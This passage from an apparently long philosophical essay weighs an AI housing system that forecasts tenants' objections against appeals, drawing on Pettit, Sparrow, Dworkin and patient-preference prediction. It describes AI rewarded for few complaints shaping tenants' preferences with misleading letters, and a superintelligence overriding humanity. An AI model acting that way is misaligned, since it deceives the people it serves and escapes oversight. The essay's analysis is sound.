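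*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives this problem a mathematical form. The standard model of an AI system making decisions over time, a Markov decision process (MDP), consists of the possible states of the world, the system's possible actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. This model assumes that the reward function stays the same. The paper's Dynamic Reward MDP replaces the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently wants. The system's actions can change θ, so the same person may score the same event differently at different times.

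Suppose tenants expect rent support within seven days, but the authority takes 20. It could hire staff and pay the support on time, at a cost equivalent to 4 points, or spend a year sending letters that describe 20 days as normal, at almost no cost.

| | Value by tenants' original standards | Value by their later standards |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in 7 days | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Pay in 20 days and send the letters | −5 | 8 |

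The authority should hire staff if it goes by the tenants' original standards, and send the letters if it goes by their later ones. More data about tenants won't settle which standards to use, since both describe them accurately. Counting objections automatically means using the later standards, because the tenants deciding whether to object have already read the letters.

The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change. How strongly a given system would respond to these incentives depends on what actions it can take. A system that can only alter payments has little scope to influence tenants, but one that also writes the letters has a great deal, and may not need anything as crude as a campaign to lower their expectations. If it is rewarded for receiving few objections, it will send a short letter that leaves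 out the calculation, because including it would let more tenants spot mistakes.

Banning all influence on tenants' preferences wouldn't work either, because even a clear and honest explanation of the rules changes what people expect. Such an explanation may prevent complaints by helping tenants understand that their payments are correct. A misleading explanation could also prevent complaints, so we can't tell from the number of complaints whether tenants were misled.

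Pre-emption can also raise expectations. In *难以承受的关怀*, 易 and 孟 studied two cases in which Chinese officials brought services to people's homes without waiting for a request. The visits raised hopes that a standard service couldn't meet, and residents disliked having official business in their private lives. 易 and 孟 advise governments to leave some things undone. An official in Beijing also said that solving one resident's problem often prompts complaints from others. These new complaints may be healthy, since people have learned that complaining works. But a system built to minimise complaints would count them as failures, and would score better by solving problems where the neighbours can't see.

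### Reasons that come from arguing

An objection often doesn't exist in a tenant's mind before she speaks, although both the forecasts and the criticism of them have mostly been based on the assumption that it does. Suppose a tenant receives a letter that counts her teenage son's apprentice wages as household income. She feels that the amount is wrong but can't say why. At the appeals office, a clerk explains that the son's wages help to pay for the home. She replies that he spends most of them on train fares to the workshop. The clerk says that adults who commute get no allowance for fares. She goes home, talks to two other parents, and returns with a new argument: the rule gives apprentices a reason to leave home or quit. She wanted more money when she opened the letter, but now she wants a different rule, for reasons that neither she nor the clerk had before they argued.

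*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) explains why exchanges like this produce knowledge. It discusses the people who label data, test AI systems and draft rules for them, but several of its points apply to appeals. When one person makes a claim and another denies it, each expects the other to give reasons, so more evidence comes out. Each also has a motive to look for support for their own side and faults in the other's case. Someone who looks only for evidence in their own favour reasons badly alone, but can improve a group's reasoning when another member looks for evidence on the other side. For example, groups whose members disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule.

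Disagreement is also evidence. If a careful colleague rejects your conclusion, you have some reason to be less confident in it, even before you hear why. Fazelpour and Fleisher call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable your reasoning is. An authority that quietly changes each disputed decision removes the disagreement from its records, and its managers may become more confident in the rule about apprentices than they should be.

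Some of this knowledge depends on people comparing their experiences. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy which holds that members of a marginalised group can come to understand their situation better than outsiders do, but only by reflecting on it together. The tenant had to compare letters with the two other parents to see that the rule affected apprentices in general. If the system had predicted the three objections and adjusted the payments, none of the parents would have had a letter to compare.

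Fazelpour and Fleisher say that diverse perspectives help most with tasks that are complex or uncertain, or that require knowledge of particular circumstances, and may add little to routine ones. Correcting an old wage figure is routine, so the tenant who lost half her shifts would probably have contributed no new idea by appealing. Disputes about lodgers, apprentices and part-time sons depend more on particular circumstances. The benefits also require a real exchange, so an appeals office that only lets tenants tick a box and wait for a verdict would produce few new reasons.

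### Simulating the argument

A defender of accommodation can reply that a better model would also simulate the argument between a tenant and a clerk. If an AI can predict what a committee would decide, as Charlie maintained, it can also predict what these two would say to each other. The trained delegates already did something similar when they wrote people's criticisms for them. A simulated tenant could even think of the train fares before any real tenant did. The authority could run thousands of such arguments before adopting a rule, including arguments on behalf of people who would never dare to appeal.

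The reply is right that an authority could find many good reasons in this way, and it should try. The reply is weaker when people would respond to an argument by looking for facts. A simulated mother can suggest that fares might be high, but she can't produce her son's tickets or ask the parents next door. This gap narrows as the authority gathers more data, just as the closed bank account stopped mattering once the bank reported it automatically.

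Simulated agreement is also weaker evidence than real agreement. Fazelpour and Fleisher observe that a conclusion gains support when people reach it by different lines of reasoning. Fifty tenants who separately conclude that a rule is unfair provide such support, but one model playing all fifty may repeat the same mistake in every role, much as the delegates on Habermolt tended to write similar opinions.

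The same argument can also end in different ways. Suppose the authority simulates the conversation about the apprentice 100 times, varying the order of the points and the clerk's manner. The tenant accepts the rule in 60 runs and rejects it in 40. Even if these proportions are exactly right, they don't show what she thinks, because she hasn't had the conversation or made up her mind yet. If the authority acted on the more common result, it would be choosing her conclusion for her. It could also raise the number of acceptances from 60 to 90 by having the simulated clerk open with a more persuasive example, and a system that scores well when few people object has a strong incentive to do this.

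A simulation like this needs checking against real conversations, so some tenants would have to argue with clerks. They can do that only if they know what the authority first decided and still have somewhere to take their objection.

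## Benevolent power and freedom from domination

Suppose the housing system forecasts every objection correctly and the managers act on all of them. The managers have no wish to stop, but they could do so tomorrow, and once the appeals office has closed, the tenants have little power to prevent it. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University, has argued for three decades that people in this position are unfree, however kindly the powerful treat them. If he is right, tenants need a power to object even when their objections contain no new information.

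### The kindly master

Pettit's theory, republicanism, has its roots in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US party. Roman writers contrasted the free citizen with the slave, who lived under a master's will. A kind master might let his slave trade, travel and marry as he pleased, and never give him an order. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them, and by that standard this slave is free as long as his master leaves him alone. As Goldwater (2020) explains in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Pettit objects that it is absurd to call the slave free, so freedom must require more than the absence of interference.

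Berlin compared freedom to having open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. A slave may walk through every door he likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets him. Pettit concludes that freedom is non-domination, which requires open doors and no doorkeeper.

Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, gave a definition that Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies to technology companies. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

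1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so with impunity and at will.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Interference includes more than force. A landlord who locks the laundry room removes an option. If he charges £5 to enter, he replaces the option with a worse one, and if he falsely tells tenants that the machines are broken, he misrepresents it. All three are interference, but an accident isn't. In Hamilton's example, someone who unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat on the train has done her no injustice.

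The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving home and changing jobs. Pettit's standard for protecting them is the "eyeball test", which requires less than total protection. People should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on someone's power to interfere. A tenant's situation fails this test if she dares not criticise the authority at a public meeting because its managers also decide her rent support.

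### Tracking interests and being forced to track them

The case for accommodation seems strongest on the second condition, power at will. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit explained that interference is arbitrary when the choice "is not forced to track" what the interests of the people affected require, according to their own judgements. The housing system tracks the tenants' own judgements, perhaps more closely than any human official could, but nothing forces the managers to keep using it this way.

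Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains the change with an example from Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012). You want to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your alcohol cabinet and make her promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When she makes you wait, she interferes with your choice, but on your terms, so she doesn't dominate you. If she had taken the key on her own initiative because she thought it would be good for you, she would dominate you, even if she also returned it at 24 hours' notice.

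The same distinction applies to automatic corrections. One tenant instructs the authority to update her wage record every month without asking her, and she can withdraw the instruction at any time. Her neighbour gets identical updates because the managers have decided that tenants prefer them. Both receive the right amount of money, but only the first tenant controls the arrangement. Accommodation as such is therefore compatible with republicanism, and a tenant who can't face filling in another form may be freer if she can delegate the task.

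### From non-domination to contestatory democracy

Protecting people from private masters takes laws against violence, fraud and unfair dismissal, and enough public assistance that nobody has to accept a bad bargain in order to eat. But a state strong enough to provide all this could also become a master. Pettit proposes that citizens share equally in controlling the state. Giving every citizen a veto wouldn't work, because citizens disagree and the state could then do nothing.

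Elections provide part of this control by letting voters choose who proposes laws and policies. They are a poor check on how officials treat particular people, since a majority can overlook a minority and no election turns on one tenant's wage figure. Pettit therefore adds contestation, through which courts, ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints) and public campaigns can test what elected governments do. In *Republicanism* he wrote that a decision escapes being arbitrary if the people affected can "more or less effectively contest" it when it doesn't answer to their interests or ideas. This is contestatory democracy, and it has three requirements:

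- **A basis in reasons.** The decision must rest on considerations that all sides recognise as relevant. If the authority counts a lodger's rent as income, it has to say so and say why. A tenant can't argue with a score.
- **A channel.** People need to know what the authority decided and have a way to challenge it. Pettit mentions the courts, the media and the streets, and wants independent bodies to publish reliable statistics about the government's performance.
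- **A forum that must respond.** Somebody other than the original decision-maker has to hear the challenge, judge it on its merits and be able to get the decision changed.

This doesn't mean that everyone who complains should win. A decision passes Pettit's "tough-luck test" if the people who lose have reason to see the result as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile or indifferent will. Suppose elected councillors adopt the lodger rule after a public debate, and a tribunal with the power to strike it down upholds it. A tenant who loses £60 a month can regard this as bad luck. If the managers wrote the rule in private and can waive it for anyone they choose, she has no assurance that bad luck is all it was.

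Silent accommodation meets none of the three requirements, because the tenant never learns of the original decision. It also conflicts with the principle, which Pettit takes from the rule of law, that the state should treat like cases alike. Suppose two neighbours lose the same number of shifts and the system makes the same mistake about both. It forecasts that only one will object, so it corrects only that neighbour's claim. Their payments then differ only because of their temperaments. An appeals office also corrects only the claims of people who complain, but the quieter neighbour can still change her mind and appeal.

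### Who could switch the accommodation off

Several people could end the accommodation without the tenants' agreement.

| Who could end it | How | What tenants could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Ignore any objection that costs more than £50 a month | Write to the managers |
| Engineers | Raise the probability at which the system changes a decision | Nothing, unless someone tells them |
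| The company supplying the model | Alter the model or withdraw it | Nothing directly, as they have no contract with it |
| Elected councillors | Cut the budget for changed decisions | Vote against them at the next election |

Tenants would then start receiving wrong refusals again. Some could go to court if they found a lawyer, but the office that used to hear them would be gone, along with its experienced staff. The managers therefore meet Pettit's conditions. They can interfere with little fear of the consequences, and the decisions affect whether people can stay in their homes.

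If the law entitles a tenant to rent support, refusing it leaves her worse off than she had a right to be, though the managers might object that the support is a gift and that withdrawing a gift isn't interference. Pettit does say that an offer people are free to reject adds to their options. But even where the support is a gift, he warns that people who lack food or housing may have to depend on philanthropic or exploitative offers, which exposes them to domination.

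Power of this kind can change people's behaviour even if nobody ever uses it. Hamilton describes a man shopping online for an engagement ring who hides his searches so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. A tenant of the housing authority could act similarly. If she hears that the system favours people likely to object, she has a reason to send angry letters all year, just as a slave has a reason to flatter his master. She would be trying to influence the system's predictions about her because she can't hold anyone to account.

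Automation may still reduce some kinds of domination. According to Hamilton, the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and don't get hungry or proud. A tenant who used to depend on one clerk's mood might well be freer under a fixed rule. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, citizens need enough influence over the bank's officials to challenge the results. Otherwise, the algorithm may simply transmit its creators' will. Automation can shift power from many clerks to the few people who write the rules.

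Hamilton adds that these few people may be beyond the control of the public that the system affects. Technology companies operate across borders and change their products faster than states can regulate them. If the authority rents its model from a foreign company, winning control over the managers may not give tenants control over the model.

### A superintelligence that wishes us well

At the housing authority, the managers hold the power and use the AI as a tool. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers an AI that holds the power itself. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might "keep us as pets". Many researchers who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain) have tried to make sure it would be friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness wouldn't be enough. A pet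 with a kind owner may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it.

Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid being a master. It might interfere only when this served people's interests, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. It might ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions. Sparrow grants that this is better, but says that power must be "hostage to reason", which requires more than listening to reason. Citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to check their government and, as a last resort, overthrow it. The literature on superintelligence assumes that people could not do this to such an AI.

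Finally, a superintelligence's designers might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that people would remain subject to its whims if it could harm them whenever it wanted to. To preserve their freedom, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and notes that permanently fixing an AI's motives would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

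In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. Luck applies Sparrow's argument to an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. People couldn't overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal, so if the argument is sound, everyone should hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who finds that conclusion hard to accept has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free.

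Luck argues against complete freedom from domination by comparing two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck says the second future is better, even though the AI dominates people. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing it would sacrifice the intimacy and care that children need. On this view, people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something good could still stop them from doing serious wrong.

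Luck's example is persuasive when everyone who could check the power is about to commit an atrocity. Preventing ordinary wrongdoing doesn't require an uncontrolled master, since courts can stop people from harming others and citizens can in turn control the courts. Luck doesn't claim to be confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, and people who could not contest its decisions would have trouble finding out whether it was. The argument also gives the housing managers little support for closing the appeals office, which would save salaries but prevent no atrocity. An AI that wanted to maximize tenants' freedom would presumably keep the office open.

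### Whether only the probability matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a version of the view that Pettit rejects. As the political theorist Moen describes it, people are free to do whatever nobody prevents them from doing. Carter and Kramer say this view can explain what is wrong with having a powerful master, because a master who might interfere makes it less likely that the slave will be able to do various things, and so reduces the slave's overall freedom. On their view, if there is no chance that the master will interfere, the slave has lost no freedom. Carter adds that once people take these probabilities into account, they will reach the same conclusions about how free someone is whether they use this theory or Pettit's.

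A calculation shows where the theories differ. The probability that the authority wrongly refuses a valid claim is the probability that its managers want to refuse it, multiplied by the probability that they succeed if they want to:

P(refusal) = P(want) × P(success, if they want it)

| | Managers want to refuse | They succeed if they want to | Valid claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind managers, no panel | 1% | 100% | 1% |
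| Harsh managers, strong panel | 10% | 10% | 1% |

If nothing else matters, tenants are equally free in both places. Pettit thinks those in the second are freer, because their protection doesn't depend on what the managers want. If a financial crisis makes managers in both places want to refuse half of all claims, the first authority will wrongly refuse 50% and the second only 5%.

Carter and Kramer can answer that a careful estimate would already include the chance of a financial crisis. This is a good reply, and it means both theories will usually recommend keeping the panel, because nobody can be sure that managers will stay kind. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that republicans neglect probability. They argue that republicans want to make interference as improbable as possible whatever the powerful would like to do, which means reducing the second factor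 in the formula.

Pettit also adapts Berlin's objection to the view that people are unfree only when something blocks the option they prefer. On that view, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, which would make freedom too easy to achieve. Pettit argues that, likewise, if freedom depended only on the probability of interference, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. Carter and Kramer reply that a slave who has to flatter his master can no longer speak his mind and still be left alone, so he is less free on their theory too.

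The remaining case is a master who won't interfere whatever the slave does. Pettit (2026) argues in *Domination and Subordination* that people have two separate grounds for concern: the probability that someone will interfere, and the fact that someone has the power to. The second remains even if the probability is tiny. This distinction hardly matters for human masters, since no human being is that reliable. It matters much more for AI, because developers might one day show that a system's chance of mistreating anyone is close to zero. Carter and Kramer would then have almost no objection, while Pettit's would be as strong as ever. Readers who feel that the perfectly reliable master still wrongs the slave will side with Pettit, and I know of no calculation that could persuade those who don't.

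### Whether the complaint is really about rank

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, shares much of Pettit's unease about masters but thinks Pettit misdescribes its source. As Pettit summarises Kolodny's view, people object to being ranked below another person in a social hierarchy. Someone can be subordinate because another person has power over her, because others have more power in society, or because others are more highly regarded for no good reason. On this view, subordination exists only between individual human beings, and only if they register the difference, for example when the stronger welcomes it or the weaker feels afraid or grateful.

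If Kolodny is right, an AI can't subordinate anyone, because it isn't a natural person. Sparrow's superintelligence might be dangerous, but people wouldn't be its inferiors in Kolodny's sense. At the housing authority, the tenants' complaint would be against the managers. Kolodny thinks officials' power need not make them anyone's superiors if they use it only for impersonal reasons, live under the same rules, answer to citizens and give them equal opportunity to influence decisions. He leaves open whether the last condition, the distinctively democratic one, is always necessary.

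Pettit replies with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit thinks Nora needs a change in the law. If subordination were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her and regretting his power, and Nora could help by refusing to feel submissive, which places an odd burden on her. The same goes for the tenants, because managers who regret their power over rent support can still use it, and so can whoever replaces them.

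Pettit admits that Kolodny may mean his conditions as binding rules and not as ideals for decent officials. If they are binding, the two theories would recommend similar institutions. They still differ over the tenant who never learns that her payment depended on the managers' goodwill. Pettit holds that she was dominated all along, while on his reading of Kolodny it is hard to say how she was subordinate if she was never aware of it. On that reading, secrecy is much less of a problem for Kolodny than for Pettit.

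### Whether anyone could be free from domination

Simpson makes a more radical objection, that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. If one wants to attack, the slave is at the mercy of the other two, since either could join in. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated even if all three are benevolent, because he is safe only as long as they don't jointly change their minds, and goodwill doesn't count as protection in Pettit's theory.

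Everyone who lives among other people is in this slave's position, since some group of neighbours could always overpower them. The state can restrain the neighbours, but then the people must be able to restrain the state. Simpson says that if the people can act together strongly enough to control a government, they can also act together against any individual, and if they can't, the government dominates everyone.

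Lovett and Pettit answer that a group has a power only if it is ready to use it. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and two strangers who live nearby would each like to attack her but would need the other's help. They are only a potential threat until each knows what the other wants and they have some obvious way of joining forces. By contrast, suppose a Black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers dominate him, even if nobody says a word, because they all know that if one of them orders him out, the rest will help.

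In a 2026 paper, Pettit explains this in terms of plans. A corporation can make new plans to suit new circumstances, but the people, acting together, can follow only the plans their institutions provide, such as voting, protesting and going to court. Similarly, the rules of the road let drivers cooperate to avoid collisions but give them no way to cooperate in attacking cyclists. Kolodny objects that the people could harm an individual simply by no longer restraining the state. Pettit replies that they have no shared plan for that either.

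This reply answers Simpson's dilemma, but it accepts part of what critics of non-domination say. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave might have good reason to fear three masters who could easily join forces, even though the masters don't yet dominate him, and they explain his fear by the probability that the masters will organise. So probability explains an important part of what people fear from the powerful, much as Carter and Kramer say. Non-domination also depends on habits, not just laws, because Lovett and Pettit expect norms to discourage citizens from ganging up. Simpson himself concludes that freedom needs civic virtue.

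Accommodation can weaken both conditions tenants need to restrain the authority: knowing that others share their grievance and having a way to act on it. When the system quietly corrects the claims of those who would have objected, no tenant discovers that 50 others had the same problem, and closing the office removes the obvious place to take it. The 1,000 tenants are left with only the potential to act together. This can happen even if the managers don't intend it and each correction is kind.

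### A constraint inside the machine

The authority might try to remove the domination by making the AI incapable of issuing a decision that it predicts a tenant will reject with good reason. Pettit's theory leaves some room for this. According to Simpson, Pettit generally requires a check on power to come from outside the powerful agent, but accepts an internal one if it is disabling, as a phobia is. A paralysing fear of knives counts because it makes a man unable to stab anyone, whatever he wants, while a moral conviction doesn't because he could act against it.

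An AI with a disabling constraint might therefore not dominate the tenants, even if it were very powerful. But the constraint binds only the AI, so the managers can order a new version without it, and a corrigible system will let them. The tenants would still depend on the managers' willingness to keep the constraint.

The engineers could make it impossible for anyone to alter the system. The managers would lose their power over it, but the tenants wouldn't gain any. If the system had a wrong idea of what counts as a good reason, the tenants couldn't correct it, which is Sparrow's worry about fixed motives. In Pettit's terms, the system might then resemble a natural obstacle, such as a river without a bridge, because it could prevent people from doing things that matter to them without dominating them.

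A third design gives the affected people some control. The authority could change the constraint only with the consent of a body that tenants elect, and an independent auditor could test whether the system still complied with it. This is closest to the example of the friend with the key, who makes you wait because you told her to. Republicans disagree about how much of this is necessary. Lovett and Pettit report that some require the affected person to exercise control directly or indirectly, while others accept well-designed legal or constitutional limits, or control by people who make common cause with her. All of them require protection that would hold even if the powerful changed their minds, which a constraint that the managers can delete doesn't provide.

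A constraint can protect tenants who do not know about it. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make someone immune whether or not she is aware of them. But somebody has to maintain the constraint, and tenants who have never heard of it will not notice if it disappears.

### A right without power behind it

A formal right to object can also fail to remove domination. The managers might treat the appeals panel's rulings as advice, or accept them as binding but print the panel's address in small type. If they wrongly refuse 100 claims, perhaps 60 tenants notice the mistake, 30 of them appeal, 24 win, and the managers pay 22. The other 78 refusals stand, so managers who want to refuse valid claims will usually succeed.

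Suppose the authority now explains every calculation, pays for advisers and has to obey the panel. If 95 tenants notice, 76 appeal and 68 win, 32 wrong refusals stand. The right to appeal is formally the same in both cases, but tenants in the second are much harder to mistreat. This is why Pettit wants the law to provide education, reliable information and legal help along with rights. He adds that law can't do everything, because people also have to be brave enough to use it. Lovett and Pettit similarly argue that citizens may fail to control a democratic government if it intimidates them, or if they have become too apathetic to support those who protest.

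The panel needs limits of its own, or it becomes another master. It is less dangerous than the managers if it can act only when a tenant appeals, must publish its reasons, and can't reduce what she already receives. A higher court can correct its errors.

Tenants can have standby control over the managers without appealing often, just as the doorkeeper controls the slave's choices without ever shutting a door. If managers know that a panel will probably review a wrong refusal and can reverse it, they have a reason to decide properly the first time. The office's low use, which the managers cite as evidence for closing it, could therefore mean either that the office is working or that tenants have given up on it. The authority needs to find out whether tenants know about the office and expect it to help them.

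## Whether a predicted objection can replace a real one

While the appeals office is open, a tenant who accepts her letter has passed up a chance to dispute it. Once the office closes, the authority has only a forecast that she would not have objected, and it acts as though she had agreed. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning agreement a person never gave but would have given under certain conditions. If hypothetical consent is as good as real consent, the office loses much of its purpose.

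### Agreements that nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical agreement does not bind people as a real one does, because a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was criticising John Rawls, who had defended two principles of justice as the ones people would choose if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Suppose Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, and on Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. A court could not fairly use the fact that he would have agreed on Monday to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

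People who appeal to hypothetical agreement are often making a different argument. In Dworkin's example, poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short, and one says they would all have agreed beforehand to throw in such a hand. Dworkin thinks this player is really arguing that throwing it in is fair, and that the imaginary agreement adds nothing. Likewise, if the authority tells a tenant that she would have accepted its rule on lodgers' rent, it is really claiming that the rule is reasonable, and she may have an argument against that.

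But Dworkin made an exception that supports the managers' case. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him blood if there is every reason to think he would agree. Dworkin says the man loses nothing by not being consulted, because his will already favored the transfusion at the time. A good forecast of what a tenant wants today resembles the transfusion more than the painting, but a forecast based on what she would have accepted last year, before she learned how the authority treats lodgers, is closer to the painting.

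### Deep commitments and the last word

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a blood transfusion that could save them. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it and who regards that faith as part of who she is. The other is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the frightened man, but that treating the believer is at least more troubling because it goes against something close to the core of her self. His concern, which he calls nonalienation, is that people should be able to live by the commitments they identify with. Hypothetical consent can serve this concern because a doctor can respect a patient's commitments without speaking to her.

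One objection is that the patient's reasons for agreeing, such as her wish to live, already justify the transfusion, so her hypothetical agreement adds nothing. Enoch replies that the doctor needn't care which reason she would have had. She might have agreed out of love for her family or to finish a philosophy paper. Her hypothetical agreement may itself make the treatment permissible, whatever her reason for it.

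Enoch's other example is a family dinner. His daughter worries about his health and won't pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments is at stake, and she may be right about his health, but he should have the last word on his own food. Enoch calls this concern for having the last word sovereignty. Hypothetical consent can't satisfy it, because sovereignty is about who decides, and he has actually decided to have the salt. In politics, Enoch says, a government that fits everyone's deep commitments but gives them no say is still a dictatorship.

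The housing forecasts don't fully serve even nonalienation, because they predict whether tenants would complain but not what commitments lie behind the complaints. Suppose the authority plans to pay rent support straight to landlords, and two tenants would object. One dislikes any change but would be glad of this one within a month. The other spent years with a husband who controlled her money, and has sworn to pay her own bills. The system may give both the same probability of objecting. It would need much more information about their lives to determine that overriding the second tenant would be worse.

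Enoch also mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, about a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you correctly predict that she would say yes, you can wrong her by not asking.

### Patients who cannot answer

Medicine offers the best test of predicted consent, because doctors regularly have to treat people who can't speak for themselves. Relatives usually decide for them and try to choose as the patient would. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 studies that compared 2,595 patients' answers about hypothetical illnesses with their relatives' guesses. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that relatives guess wrong in about a third of cases in such tests. Many relatives also find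 the task distressing.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and a statistical model would estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from facts such as age, sex and religion. Rid and Wendler suggested that the estimate could help doctors and relatives discuss treatment, determine the treatment unless a relative objected, or determine it unless there were compelling reasons to think the estimate contradicted the patient's values.

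Critics replied that a prediction from demographic facts isn't based on the patient's own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and earlier answers. The predictor would also estimate how she wants others to decide for her, for instance whether she cares more about getting her preferred treatment or about involving her family. Some people may object to a machine inferring their wishes from their social media posts, so the proposal lets anyone refuse the predictor in advance.

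The technology looks feasible. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite an early prototype, built by other researchers with different methods, that reached up to 70.6% accuracy, about as accurate as relatives or better. They say a predictor should identify treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear of needles would have made her refuse it. This is nonalienation in Enoch's sense, so a good predictor may, by design, give a different answer from the one she would have given.

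Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when nothing better is available, but rank them below anything the patient has decided for herself. An advance directive, which states what treatment she wants if she loses capacity, is better evidence than an inference. Signing one is also an act that settles the matter, much as a tenant settles a dispute by withdrawing her appeal. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary".

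Defenders of prediction answer that few people sign advance directives. Earp and colleagues point to decades of campaigns with limited success, and to a review that found no evidence that planning ahead made care more likely to match patients' goals. This is a strong reply when a patient is in a coma and nobody can ask what they want, but it doesn't justify predicting a tenant's objection when the housing authority can phone the tenant and ask.

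### When the person can be asked

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) discusses patients who can speak for themselves. Hannah Jones, a British girl whose case was in the news in 2008, refused a heart transplant. She later accepted one, and at 18 said she was glad she had changed her mind. With a perfect predictor, her doctors could have known this when she refused. Wilkinson and colleagues think such a forecast would be a reason, though not a decisive one, to oppose the choice of a child who can't yet fully weigh it. But they say doctors ordinarily may not operate on a patient who is mature enough to decide and refuses, however beneficial the operation would be. All three writers also helped to propose the personalised predictor, so this limit on prediction comes from its supporters.

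Prediction may still help competent adults. Wilkinson and colleagues describe "digital life models", which would simulate how someone might later feel about a choice she is considering. She would consult the forecast and then decide.

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, found widely differing attitudes to prediction and suggests a similar explanation. Doctors who understand autonomy as sovereignty may see no use for prediction, while those who understand it as living by one's own values may welcome it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 relatives and other surrogates with experience of deciding for patients supported prediction, but many insisted that they should determine how the decision is made.

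Most housing tenants are conscious and competent, so a forecast can be evidence about what to offer them, but it can't replace their answer on matters where they should have the last word. Rent support is only partly such a matter. Sovereignty gives a tenant control over her own affairs, such as whether the authority pays her landlord directly, but she can't decide how much she receives, because the support is public money. Defenders of a procedural right need another argument to show that she should also have a hearing about the amount.

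### Someone who can answer back

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), contrasts applying a law to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a derelict house. An inspector can learn all that matters about the house by examining it, but a person has her own view of what she did and how the rule applies to it. Waldron argues that a hearing respects her dignity because it treats her as someone who can explain herself.

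Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law at Yale, developed a related view in *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1985). He thought American courts relied too heavily on comparing the errors a procedure prevents with what it costs, and asked what procedures do to people's self-respect. He argued that officials treat a claimant as an object when they decide her case in a way she can neither understand nor take part in. Because this claim is about how officials treat her, it doesn't depend on the experiments that measure whether people feel better after being heard.

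If the authority simulated everything the tenant would say and weighed it carefully, it would have her arguments, but it wouldn't have to answer her, and she wouldn't have chosen what to say. At a real hearing, she might concede a point, apologise for a late form, or refuse to discuss her son.

The dignity argument has limits. Predicting what someone wants is not insulting in itself, and friends do it constantly. A tenant who has received everything she would have asked for also has little left to contest, and courts rarely hold hearings for people who have already won. The argument applies mainly to tenants whose objections the system misses, or predicts and rejects. Mashaw himself partly supported the managers. In a 1974 article on welfare claims, he argued that appeals do little to keep a mass benefits programme accurate, since few claimants bring them, and that systematic quality control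 would protect claimants better.

### An equal say

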